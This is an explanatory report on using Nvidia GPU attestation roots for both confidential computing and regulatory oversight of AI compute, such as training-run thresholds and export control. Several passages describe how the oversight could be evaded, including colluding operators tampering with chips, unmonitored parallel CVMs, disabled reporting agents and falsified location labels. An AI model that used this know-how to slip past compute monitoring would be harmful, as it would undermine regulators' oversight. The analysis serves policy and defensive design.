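# Confidential computing and governance attestation on the same AI accelerator

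## What confidential computing and governance attestation each promise

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a customer run code and process data on someone else's computer without the owner being able to read either. Cloud companies already sell it. In governance attestation, which is newer and still mostly a proposal, a chip signs statements for an outside overseer, such as a regulator or a treaty inspector, about what the chip is, where it is or what someone has used it for. Both can start from a secret key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. The manufacturer also runs a certificate authority that certifies the key, and the key and the authority together form the chip's attestation root. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can remotely check a signature that traces back to this root.

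Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the usual accelerators for AI work, already have a hardware root of trust for confidential computing. Several researchers want to use it for oversight as well, partly because new hardware is slow to arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop governance features, and four more years to get them into enough data centres. Sharing the root raises a privacy concern, because a customer who pays to hide work from the cloud company may not want a regulator, or Nvidia, to learn about that work through the same key.

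### Four parties

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft its discharge letters. It fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further, on its own patient notes. It has no suitable hardware, so it rents eight GPUs for three days, which makes it the tenant. It wants to keep the notes and the resulting model secret, and before it uploads anything, it wants proof that the machine will keep them secret.

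The operator is the company that owns the data centre. Its staff have administrator rights on the machines and can physically open them. The operator wants to sell to customers who do not trust it, and it has secrets of its own, such as who those customers are and how busy its chips are. Nvidia, the chip maker, guards its designs and signing keys, and its certificates are useful only while everyone else trusts them.

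The fourth party is the overseer, here a regulator that wants to know whether anyone has done a very large training run. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

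If each GPU performs 10^15 operations a second, the hospital's eight GPUs can perform about 2 × 10^21 in three days, roughly a five-thousandth of the threshold. But a data centre with 10,000 such GPUs could cross the threshold in under twelve days at full speed, and the regulator cannot tell from outside which of the operator's customers are hospitals.

### How a tenant checks a machine it cannot see

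Encryption has long protected data on disk and on the network, but a processor ordinarily needs data unencrypted in memory to compute on it. In a cloud, the operator's hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read that memory.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects data and code while the data is in use. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines a TEE as an environment that assures that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use inside it, or alter its code. The consortium counts system administrators and the infrastructure's owner as unauthorised parties. A TEE can be as small as one program, but the form that matters most for AI is the confidential virtual machine (CVM). A CVM protects a whole virtual machine, including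 its operating system, so tenants can move existing software into it unchanged.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how the processor fetches encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, computes on it inside the isolated environment, and encrypts the result on its way out. The hypervisor still allocates memory and devices but can read only ciphertext. A confidential virtual machine runs on the central processor, but a GPU has its own cores and memory, so the protection has to extend to the GPU. Nvidia's setting for this is CC mode, in which the two chips encrypt the traffic between them.

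These protections help the hospital only if the operator actually provides them. The operator could claim to offer a CVM but supply an ordinary virtual machine, or a CVM with altered software. Detecting this starts with a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of firmware, software or configuration. A hash is a short string computed from the input, and in practice any change to the input produces a different string. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, and the hardware stores the results where later software cannot rewrite them.

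An attestation is a signed report of these measurements and other facts. According to ANSSI, it contains a hash of the code, the processor model, the firmware version and a unique identifier that the manufacturer assigned to the processor. The hardware signs the report with an internal key, and certificates link that key to the manufacturer. The requester first sends a nonce, a random number that the signed report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

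The hospital can then upload the patient notes encrypted and keep the decryption key on a server elsewhere, which releases the key only to a machine whose attestation passes. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) describe building nearly the same setup, with an encrypted model making inferences on sample health data. ANSSI points out that proof of a genuine TEE is meaningless without proof of which code runs in it, because the wrong program in a genuine TEE could send the notes to an attacker.

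### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334, provides the common vocabulary for such exchanges. It separates three main roles. The attester produces evidence, a set of claims about itself, each asserting one fact, such as a firmware version. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements expected from a sound machine, and issues a result. The relying party acts on that result. The manufacturer usually serves as endorser, vouching that the attester's key is genuine and well protected.

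In the hospital's case, the CVM and the GPUs are the attesters and the key server is the relying party. The key server can also act as the verifier, since one machine may hold several roles, or it can leave verification to a separate service. The GPU check can also take place inside the CVM. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a relying party in the CVM that sends the GPU a nonce and uses the reply to confirm that it is a genuine Nvidia Hopper GPU with CC mode on.

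Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route the messages. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and shows it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The choice matters a good deal when the relying party is a regulator, because a passport could reduce the hospital's three days to one line reading "compliant". With a background check, the regulator would hold the raw evidence unless someone encrypted it, and that evidence can include the identifiers of individual chips.

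RFC 9334 also states that one device may need to produce evidence for different relying parties and different purposes. The architecture therefore allows a GPU to produce evidence for both a hospital and a regulator. However, the RFC is informational and prescribes no protocol, and it does not specify what any real chip can sign.

### What an overseer would ask a chip to sign

Governance attestation is attestation to a third party with an oversight role rather than to the tenant. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes an early version, in which a customer uses confidential computing to prove some property of a workload to its cloud provider, or directly to a regulator, and shares only the result. Later proposals involve roughly five kinds of claim. Ansari rated the readiness of mechanisms for each, and the hospital's case shows what the claims would mean in practice.

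| Kind of claim | In the hospital's case | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | These are eight genuine GPUs, listed in a registry | Near-term |
| Location | They are in the country where the operator says they are | Near-term in software; needs research if it must strongly resist tampering |
| Amount of computation | The job took fewer than 10^25 operations | Needs research |
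| Type of workload | The job was AI training and not, say, a weather simulation | Deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasive ones |
| Which model or code ran | The GPUs ran this training program on this base model | Needs research |

The fairly good rating for workload type is based on classifiers that use power draw, network traffic and chip utilisation data from the operator's own monitoring, not on attestation. Export-control officials want to know some of the same things. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for methods that could be running within about a year to establish where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Only their location check uses the chip's ability to attest. For users and uses, they rely on customer screening, company records and audits.

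Commercial infrastructure only partly supports claims about models. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a third party could confirm that a given output came from a specific model in a specific TEE. It estimates that companies could comply with a mandate for such confirmation within two to three years by adapting existing infrastructure. It also found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents a confidential inference service.

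The regulator wants to know how much computation the hospital's job used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains how hardware might be used to answer this without revealing the details. Each device issues a receipt for the operations it contributed to a result, signed by a separate processor beside the AI chip. Other devices add up the receipts and replace the exact sum with a bound. Eight receipts from the hospital's GPUs would become a statement that the job used fewer than 10^25 operations, while the exact total, the length of the job and the notes would stay private.

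But the regulator asked whether *anyone* had carried out a very large run, and a receipt from the hospital can't settle that. Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the operator collects receipts for every workload in the building, none of them part of a forbidden run, and shows that together they add up to the building's full capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates checking that declared uses are accurately described from checking that there are no undeclared ones. The hospital's own job is harmless, but the operator needs its receipt to rule out a forbidden run by others in the building. Without it, eight GPUs for three days remain unexplained.

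### Who the adversary is

Confidential computing is designed for tenants who distrust the operator, but its protection has limits. The Confidential Computing Consortium says it aims to make snooping by the machine's owner uneconomic, and concedes that states may weigh the costs differently. It expects protection against someone who plugs a device into a port or listens on a memory bus, but not against long, invasive work on the chip or tampering while the chip and its keys are being made.

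ANSSI judges the technology more harshly. It lists four attackers (another tenant, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or its suppliers) and finds that hardware vendors exclude the last two from their promises. It concludes that the technology does not withstand targeted, active attacks even by a malicious administrator, although vendors advertise protection against one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, attributes part of this to a commercial choice by makers of cloud TEEs, who gave up resistance to physical attack in exchange for very low overhead. The protection may still be good enough for the hospital, because its operator is bound by contracts, keeps the hardware in locked cages, has a reputation to lose, and gains little from stealing discharge letters.

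The overseer, by contrast, may have to distrust both the operator and the tenant, who hold the hardware. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the cluster's operator must prove that no undeclared workload ran. In Petrie and colleagues' scheme, the chip's user must provide the proof. The operator and user can also be the same company, as when an AI developer trains in its own data centre. Baker and colleagues say that how to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation is an open problem, and suggest that a duty to report would help.

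The attacker's goal also changes. Under confidential computing, an operator who attacks a TEE wants the tenant's data, and the tenant opposes the operator and does the checking. Under governance attestation, the operator may want a false report, the tenant may want the same one, and together they can take a GPU out of its rack and work on it for months. Owners attacking their own devices is not a new problem. Birkholz and colleagues give mobile phones as a common case in which the owner must not be able to extract the keys. The attacker under a treaty is stronger still. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the commercial adversary as a dishonest provider cutting corners, and the treaty adversary as a state that may have influence over the chip vendors and access to the data centre before anyone else.

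The hospital's regulator sits between these extremes. It can fine a domestic cloud company and send inspectors, so it does not need an attestation that could withstand an intelligence service. Avellar and Grunewald argue that an evadable check still has value if it makes evasion expensive. That seems right for domestic rules, but it is much less reassuring for a treaty between rivals, where one successful evasion might be all a rival wants.

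### The case for sharing, in four premises

Gloria Z makes the most direct case for sharing attestation between the two uses. A third party who is not a user, developer or operator can request the same attestation that a user's software requests, and review the same published code, without seeing any user's data. If that is so, the regulator can use the attestation the hospital already relies on, and commercial customers pay for most of it. This depends on four conditions.

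1. The facts that governance needs can be stated without opening the workload. A count of operations is a promising case, since it is only a number. Petrie and colleagues admit that other questions, such as whether a model is "safe", may be too vague for a chip to answer, and then a person has to read detailed logs.

2. The reports do not expose tenants by being linked or observed. Suppose the same eight chip identifiers turn up in a report every night for a month. None of the reports mentions a patient, but whoever collects them knows when the hospital trains and how much it spends on it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence can reveal a great deal about a device and potentially about its users.

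3. The reports cover all the computation that matters. An attestation describes one CVM, and Gloria Z notes that the operator could start a second one beside it that bypasses all monitoring. By her rough figures, 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre would reach 10^24 operations, a limit in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days. At the EU's 10^25 the same leak would take some three years, so how complete the reports must be depends on where the law draws the line.

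4. Nobody can forge the reports or use the root to see more than they should. This has to hold for the operator with a soldering iron and for the regulator who would like a little more detail. It also has to hold for the chip maker, because whoever can certify a chip's key can in principle produce a valid report of anything, without possessing a chip at all.

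## How the attestation root in an Nvidia GPU works and what it signs

The hospital needs proof about eight GPUs it will never see, and that proof starts with a secret key inside each one. Nvidia publishes overviews of the process but leaves out many details, and most of the software is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University give the most complete public account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to record their exchanges with an H100 GPU, intercepted calls from the closed software, and compared what they found with Nvidia's patents. They tested one H100 at a time. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the newer Blackwell generation works somewhat differently.

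### From power-on to a signed report

Nvidia fuses a different secret key, called the device identity key, into each GPU, and nobody can change it later. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2, a small security processor inside the GPU, can read the key.

When the operator switches on the server, several small processors inside the GPU start in a fixed order. The GPU checks each one's firmware before running it, so an operator can write altered firmware to the board but the GPU won't run it. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Its boot code is in read-only memory and runs further firmware only if that firmware has a valid signature. Some boards add a separate security chip that checks the same firmware beforehand. The driver on the CPU then sends firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks Nvidia's signature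 on the first part of this firmware and starts it, and that part checks and loads the remainder. The SEC2 processor starts last.

Old firmware with a known flaw can still have a valid signature, since Nvidia signed that version too. The GPU therefore also measures what it loads, and derives a second key, the attestation key, from the fused secret and hashes of particular pieces of firmware. If that firmware changes, the same chip derives a different attestation key. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the certificate also identifies the firmware. Because the chip does this itself, Nvidia doesn't have to issue a new certificate after every update. A thief who extracted an attestation key from a GPU with flawed firmware could not use it to impersonate a GPU running the repaired version.

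The attestation key signs a report containing 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also has metadata that identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. Nvidia chose to hash registers that show whether the GPU has set up its protections properly. Hashing everything wouldn't be useful, because nobody could work out in advance the correct value of every register and memory cell.

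Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor assembles the attestation report. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia staff said the Foundation Security Processor does, but the company's patents attribute the task to SEC2. The answer doesn't affect security, because a tenant has to trust both processors anyway, but a regulator would be relying on a root whose basic layout outsiders can only infer.

### How a verifier checks the report

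The verifier first checks that the signing key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU, using a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its device identity key. The driver supplies the other three, for the authority that provisioned the chip, the GPU model and Nvidia's root authority. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root with a false chain beneath it.

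The verifier then asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. In a sample result from Intel (2026), which runs a service that checks CPUs and GPUs together, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. If certificates effectively never expire, revocation is the main way for Nvidia to withdraw trust from a stolen or broken chip. According to *GPU Claims*, Nvidia's reference list for its attestation results, a certificate can also be on hold, which adds a warning to the result.

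Once the certificates pass, the verifier fetches the report, confirms that it includes the right nonce, and checks the signature. It then checks the hashes in the report against reference values. Nvidia publishes a reference integrity manifest with every driver release, and another with every VBIOS release, listing the measurements it accepts. The verifier downloads the two manifests that match the versions in the report, checks their signatures, and compares the values one by one. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. Some records log events and user policies, which can't be listed in advance, so the tenant has to judge those itself. If everything passes, the tenant can switch the GPU to its ready state. Until then, the GPU won't run ordinary programs in CC mode.

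The tenant can run these checks with an open-source Nvidia tool inside the CVM, or send the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token with the results. The local tool still fetches manifests and revocation data from Nvidia. In RFC 9334's terms, Nvidia is therefore the endorser and the source of reference values in both cases. With the remote service, Nvidia is also the verifier, so it can observe the checks.

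Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a company post from July 2026, describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup that adds no delay to later requests. This suits the hospital, which releases its decryption key only after the check and relies on the hardware from then on. A regulator interested in three days of activity would get evidence only of the GPU's state at startup.

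### What CC mode protects

The attestation root proves what state a GPU is in, but CC mode does the protecting. The operator chooses the mode by setting a value in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The change takes effect at the next reset, which also wipes the GPU's memory. There are three modes:

- **Off.** The host can read and change the GPU's registers and memory.
- **On.** The GPU shuts the host out, encrypts its traffic with the CVM, and disables its performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what a workload is doing.
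- **Devtools.** The encryption stays on, but developers get the performance counters back so that they can tune their software. The attestation report shows when a GPU is in this mode.

With CC mode on, the driver inside the hospital's CVM and the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which works even if others can read the line between them. They derive session keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on an H100, 32 of which protect the copy engines that move bulk data. The operator never holds any of these keys, and the hardware destroys them when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets.

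The CVM then encrypts the patient notes and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the operator can read. The GPU copies the ciphertext from there and decrypts it internally. Results come back the same way. Both sides count their messages and build the count into the encryption, so the GPU rejects an old message that the operator sends again.

Most of the GPU's memory becomes a compute protected region. The H100 has no memory encryption, so data in this region is unencrypted, and access rules protect it instead. The host can't access the region, and once a compute core has used it, that core can't access memory outside it. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it on the way.

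A firewall also covers the GPU's registers, the control and status fields through which a host normally manages the chip. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16-megabyte register space of an H100, four bytes at a time, with CC mode off and then on. With it off, 7.94% of the fields, about 333,000, returned a non-zero value, and most of the others returned errors. Turning it on cut the number of non-zero fields to 1,042, and 99.78% of all fields returned zero. The 99.78% figure overstates the firewall's effect because so few fields had returned non-zero values before. Nvidia has not documented what the remaining 1,042 do, and Gu and colleagues want Nvidia to explain why they are still exposed.

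The operator can still observe some of the traffic. Gu and colleagues identified six paths for data between the CVM and the GPU and looked for leaks in each:

| Path | What the host can see or do |
|---|---|
| Management commands from the driver | Read the headers but not the contents; possibly make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands |
| Small memory transfers | Estimate their size from how long they take |
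| Error reports | See that an error occurred |
| Shared CPU–GPU memory management | Read and alter some queue positions, though signatures should block altered commands |
| Erasing of freed memory | Watch it happen and tamper with the signal that it has finished |
| CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

Gu and colleagues did not find any tenant data in plaintext on these paths, but an operator could learn something about the timing of the hospital's job. The open question about CUDA is more serious than its place in the table suggests, because the CUDA path carries the patient notes and the model. The researchers saw the CUDA software fetch encryption keys, but they could only reason about how it uses them.

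CC mode also denies the operator information that an overseer might want. According to the Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), it limits the server's remote-management controller to anonymous data about the card's health. The workload classifiers in Ansari's ratings depend on the operator's monitoring data, so turning on CC mode to protect the tenant may make workloads harder to classify.

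### Differences between GPU generations

The hospital wants eight GPUs for one job, so the traffic between them also needs protection. In most servers this traffic runs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one CVM | One, or all eight in certain servers | Up to eight |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | The same, with a direct encrypted link planned |
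| NVLink traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind access rules | Accounts differ |

Nvidia calls the eight-GPU mode on Hopper Protected PCIe, after the connection between the CPU and the GPUs. The mode encrypts only that connection. Nvidia made it generally available with CUDA 12.8. If the hospital fine-tuned its model on eight H100s in this mode, the GPUs would exchange intermediate training results unencrypted. Gu and colleagues note that someone able to tap the NVLink connections or the switches between them might read or alter that data. On Blackwell, the data would be encrypted.

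It is less clear whether Blackwell also encrypts its memory. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, a study from ETH Zurich, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write that it does, but they had no Blackwell chip to test. Nertney and Mandakolathur present NVLink encryption as an advance over Hopper and do not mention memory encryption. Memory encryption would matter mainly against an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the memory, and Nvidia does not promise protection against such sophisticated physical attacks for either generation.

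The direct link between CPU and GPU would let the GPU read the CVM's private memory without a staging buffer. The link needs support from the CPU, the GPU and the software. Gu and colleagues found from Nvidia's driver notes that neither Hopper nor Blackwell used it yet, although developers added early support to the Linux kernel in February 2026.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area to a rack in which, according to Nvidia, 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs form a single security domain. Nvidia also now offers confidential computing without virtual machines, on dedicated servers that an AI developer operates and verifies itself. It launched this bare-metal version on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. In this arrangement, the owner of the building sees even less of the work, and the developer controls all the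 software that an overseer would want to know about.

### What CC mode costs in speed

How much CC mode slows a GPU affects how many operators will turn it on, and so how many GPUs would be producing these reports anyway. The slowdown varies a great deal with the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs on the same server with CC mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing, but the paper reports unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. Chrapek and colleagues earlier measured a rented H100, and Nvidia's July 2026 post gives its own figures for the B300.

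| Job | Hardware | Cost of CC mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text with Llama 2 7B | One H100 | 4.4 to 7.5% less output | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Generating text with Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 | 34 to 39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Generating text with Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | One B200 | Usually about 1% or less, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
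| Generating text with MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight | Asad and Grunseid |
| Generating text with Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server | 1.0 to 7.5% less output | Nvidia |
| Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | Eight B200s | 11 to 13% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |

Nvidia's post advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test settings lost 2% or less.

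Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed in CC mode, but communication is slower. Each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, the encrypted command path adds about 12 microseconds to the usual 3.5. Asad and Grunseid found that a popular text-generation program did this about 185 times for every step of its output, which adds some 2.3 milliseconds per step. On a small model, this cut output by a third, from 1,772 tokens (word fragments) a second to 1,179. Bundling many pieces of work into one submission removes nearly all of the added delay, and in a synthetic test it reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

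The 34 to 39% loss has a related cause. The software normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next, but in CC mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. A software patch restores the overlap.

Software can't eliminate the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Encryption slows training more than text generation because GPUs exchange far more data during training. An older eight-bit number format, which speeds up the arithmetic but leaves the traffic unchanged, raised the training slowdown to 24%. A slowdown of 11 to 13% would add roughly eight or nine hours to the hospital's three-day job, which a hospital would probably accept to protect patient data.

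The very large training runs that interest a regulator are a harder case because they need thousands of GPUs, while the protected group on Blackwell stops at eight. Asad and Grunseid explain that CC mode blocks the feature that lets a network card read GPU memory directly, so data bound for another server has to pass through both CPUs. They did not measure the effect. For the H100, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential machines, compared with 40 without confidential computing. An AI developer training in its own data centre has no outside operator to guard against, so it would have little reason to accept such a slowdown.

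### What the GPU's report leaves out

Version 3.0 of Nvidia's reference list has 31 claims for each GPU. About 20 of them record whether a step of the check succeeded, such as whether the verifier could download the driver's manifest. The rest list the GPU's model, unique identifier, and driver and VBIOS versions, and record whether secure boot and debugging are on and whether the measurements match. An optional claim lists the GPU's connections to the switches that link it with other GPUs.

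None of the 31 directly indicates that CC mode is on. The measured registers reflect the mode, so a relying party apparently has to infer the mode from the matching measurements and the debugging claim. That is awkward for a regulator who wants a yes or no, but a verifier could probably add an explicit claim about the mode without new hardware.

More fundamentally, the claims don't include which program is running, which model the GPU has loaded, how many operations it has performed or where it is. A GPU in the middle of a training run would produce the same claims as an identical GPU that has sat idle since startup. Nvidia designed the report to show tenants whether the chip is safe to use, and tenants already know what they plan to do with it.

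A separate report from the CPU covers the tenant's own software. The CPU runs the CVM, measures its software at launch, and signs the result with its own key, which traces back to Intel or AMD. This report doesn't cover the state of the GPU, so a relying party needs both reports. Intel's service can check a GPU alone, but Intel warns that this is not a complete confidential computing solution.

For a combined check, Intel's client software collects evidence from the CPU and up to eight GPUs and sends it to Intel. Intel verifies the CPU evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia, and includes Nvidia's answer in its own signed token. If Nvidia's service is down, the customer gets no token at all. Customers can have Intel use a local copy of the GPU verifier, but this copy still depends on Nvidia for manifests and revocation data. Nvidia's July 2026 post describes a different arrangement,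 in which Nvidia's service also checks the CPU evidence.

Software in the CVM links the CPU and GPU sides. It gathers the GPU's report and holds the session keys, so a relying party who trusts that software can conclude that this GPU is working for this CVM. The GPU's report alone doesn't identify the virtual machine it belongs to. This dependence also means that a flaw on the CPU side can undermine even a correct GPU report. Gu and colleagues note that the CVM fully controls the GPU's configuration, so anyone who breaks into the CVM has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too. They cite many published attacks on Intel's and AMD's CVMs.

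### The same report, read by a tenant and by a regulator

Intel's sample result covers eight Blackwell GPUs, so it can stand in for the hospital's result. Suppose the hospital receives this sample, starts its job, and later forwards a copy to the regulator.

| In the GPU result | What the hospital learns | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signatures, no revoked certificates | Nvidia made these chips and still vouches for them | The same |
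| A nonce | It matches the one the hospital sent, so the report is new | Nothing, since the regulator didn't choose it |
| Model GB100 and eight unique identifiers | The operator supplied the type of chip the hospital is paying for | Eight chips to look up in a registry, if one exists |
| Driver 590.48.01, a VBIOS version, matching measurements | The GPUs run firmware that Nvidia recognises | The same, which would help if a rule required a certain version |
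| Secure boot on, debugging off | Nobody is using debugging tools to look inside | The same |

The hospital also has the CPU's report. It built the CVM's disk image, so it knows what the measurement should be, and a match shows that its own program is running in the CVM. The hospital then releases the decryption key, and the patient notes go in. It doesn't need a count of operations or a statement about the type of workload, because it wrote the job.

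The regulator can verify less from the same report. It can't tell when the chips signed it, although it could fix that by sending its own nonce next time. If it also received the CPU's report, it could not interpret the hash until the hospital handed over the matching software for inspection. The notes and the finished model were not in the machine when the CPU took its measurement, so the regulator still would not see them, and neither report exposes patient information.

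The regulator wants to know about very large training runs, but it has learned only the identifiers of eight genuine GPUs, not where they are or how much work they did. Every field in the table except the nonce could be the same if those GPUs had instead spent the three days on a small part of a 10^25-operation run.

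## Statements about the chip itself, from identity to location

The hospital's attestation gave the regulator eight genuine chip identifiers but no location. Identity and location are facts about the chips rather than their workload, so they are the easiest test of the first premise, that an overseer can learn what it needs without inspecting the workload. Nvidia's GPUs can already prove their identity with a signature, but they can't determine their own location, so someone has to measure it from outside.

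Most of the demand for these facts comes from export control. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to a user, and each sale gives smugglers a chance to divert it. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

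### Nvidia Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the US to use a service called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Nvidia describes the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and says that it covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If the hospital rents its eight GPUs from a European neocloud, they would fall under the requirement.

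Nvidia introduced the service in 2025 and offers it free, mainly as a tool for spotting overheating, faulty or idle hardware. Nvidia describes the identity check as follows:

1. The operator installs an agent, a small open-source program, on each GPU server and enrols it with an account key.
2. The agent asks the GPU for its measurements, and the GPU signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root.
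3. The agent sends this evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.
4. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download a report. The check runs daily, or whenever the operator asks for one.

Nvidia built this check from its confidential-computing technology, so the chip's attestation root already has a second use. The kind of signature a tenant relies on can also identify a chip for an export auditor. But the downloaded report shows an auditor only Nvidia's verdict, and an operator could edit the file, so BIS would need to get the result directly from Nvidia or have a signature to check. The agent also gets its nonce from the service's server, so BIS has to trust Nvidia that the evidence is fresh.

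The agent also sends telemetry in near real time on power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, hardware errors and the state of the network and NVLink connections. According to Nvidia, the GPU signs only the measurements. The telemetry comes from software on the operator's server, so an operator with administrator rights could presumably falsify it.

How the service establishes location is less clear. Nvidia's *Usage*, a guide to the agent's commands, includes an optional "compute zone" label, which the operator types in. If BIS received only that label, an operator could enter "Kuala Lumpur" for a rack in Shenzhen, and the genuine signature beside it would not be evidence of the rack's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service also uses server telemetry and communication delays to check whether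 chips are where they should be. Neither Nvidia's guide nor its post on the service describes these measurements.

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has also not said when neoclouds must comply, which GPU generations count, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether BIS will get data outside audits. Nvidia does have strong leverage over these companies because they need its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia who worries about another hurdle but would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers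 get approval for GPUs.

A smuggler won't enrol, and an operator can stop the agent from reporting by removing its credentials with one command. The useful signal is therefore a chip that Nvidia sold but that never reports, or stops reporting. Finding it requires comparing the enrolled identifiers with sales records. The service now has 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years.

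### The restriction to systems outside CC mode

Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the guide for installing the agent on several versions of Linux, stated in August 2026 that the service's attestation works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only on systems that are not in CC mode. This restriction matters a great deal to the hospital. The passage about Fleet Intelligence in the November announcement does not mention CC mode, so it gives no sign that Nvidia has lifted the restriction.

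The likely reason is that CC mode gives the tenant the access to the GPU that the operator normally has. The operator usually installs the agent on a server it controls. In CC mode the GPU responds to the tenant's CVM instead, so the agent would have to run inside that CVM, alongside the patient notes, to get a signature from the GPU. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and publishes its code, so the hospital could inspect it. Even so, the hospital would have to let some of the operator's software into a CVM it rented to keep that software away from its data.

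Nvidia's separate attestation tool, which Fleet Intelligence also uses, can collect evidence in both settings. Nvidia documents a different software library for each.

| | Inside a CVM, with CC mode on | On an ordinary server, with CC mode off |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally runs the tool | The tenant | The operator |
| Library that fetches the evidence | NVML, Nvidia's general management library | Corelib |
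| Operating system | Ubuntu 22.04 or 24.04 only | Includes Red Hat and Amazon Linux for the Fleet Intelligence agent |
| GPU generations | Hopper and later | Blackwell and later for Fleet Intelligence |

An H100 in CC mode can therefore sign a report for the hospital, but Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation for H100s. The key can sign in either setting, so the obstacle seems to be the software Nvidia has built around it.

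A neocloud whose tenants want CC mode might get around the restriction by running the check between customers, with CC mode off, and then resetting the GPUs into CC mode for the hospital. BIS would have no fresh evidence for three days, which hardly matters for detecting smuggling because a diverted chip rarely comes back. But if a customer kept the same GPUs for a year, the gap between checks would be long enough to ship them anywhere.

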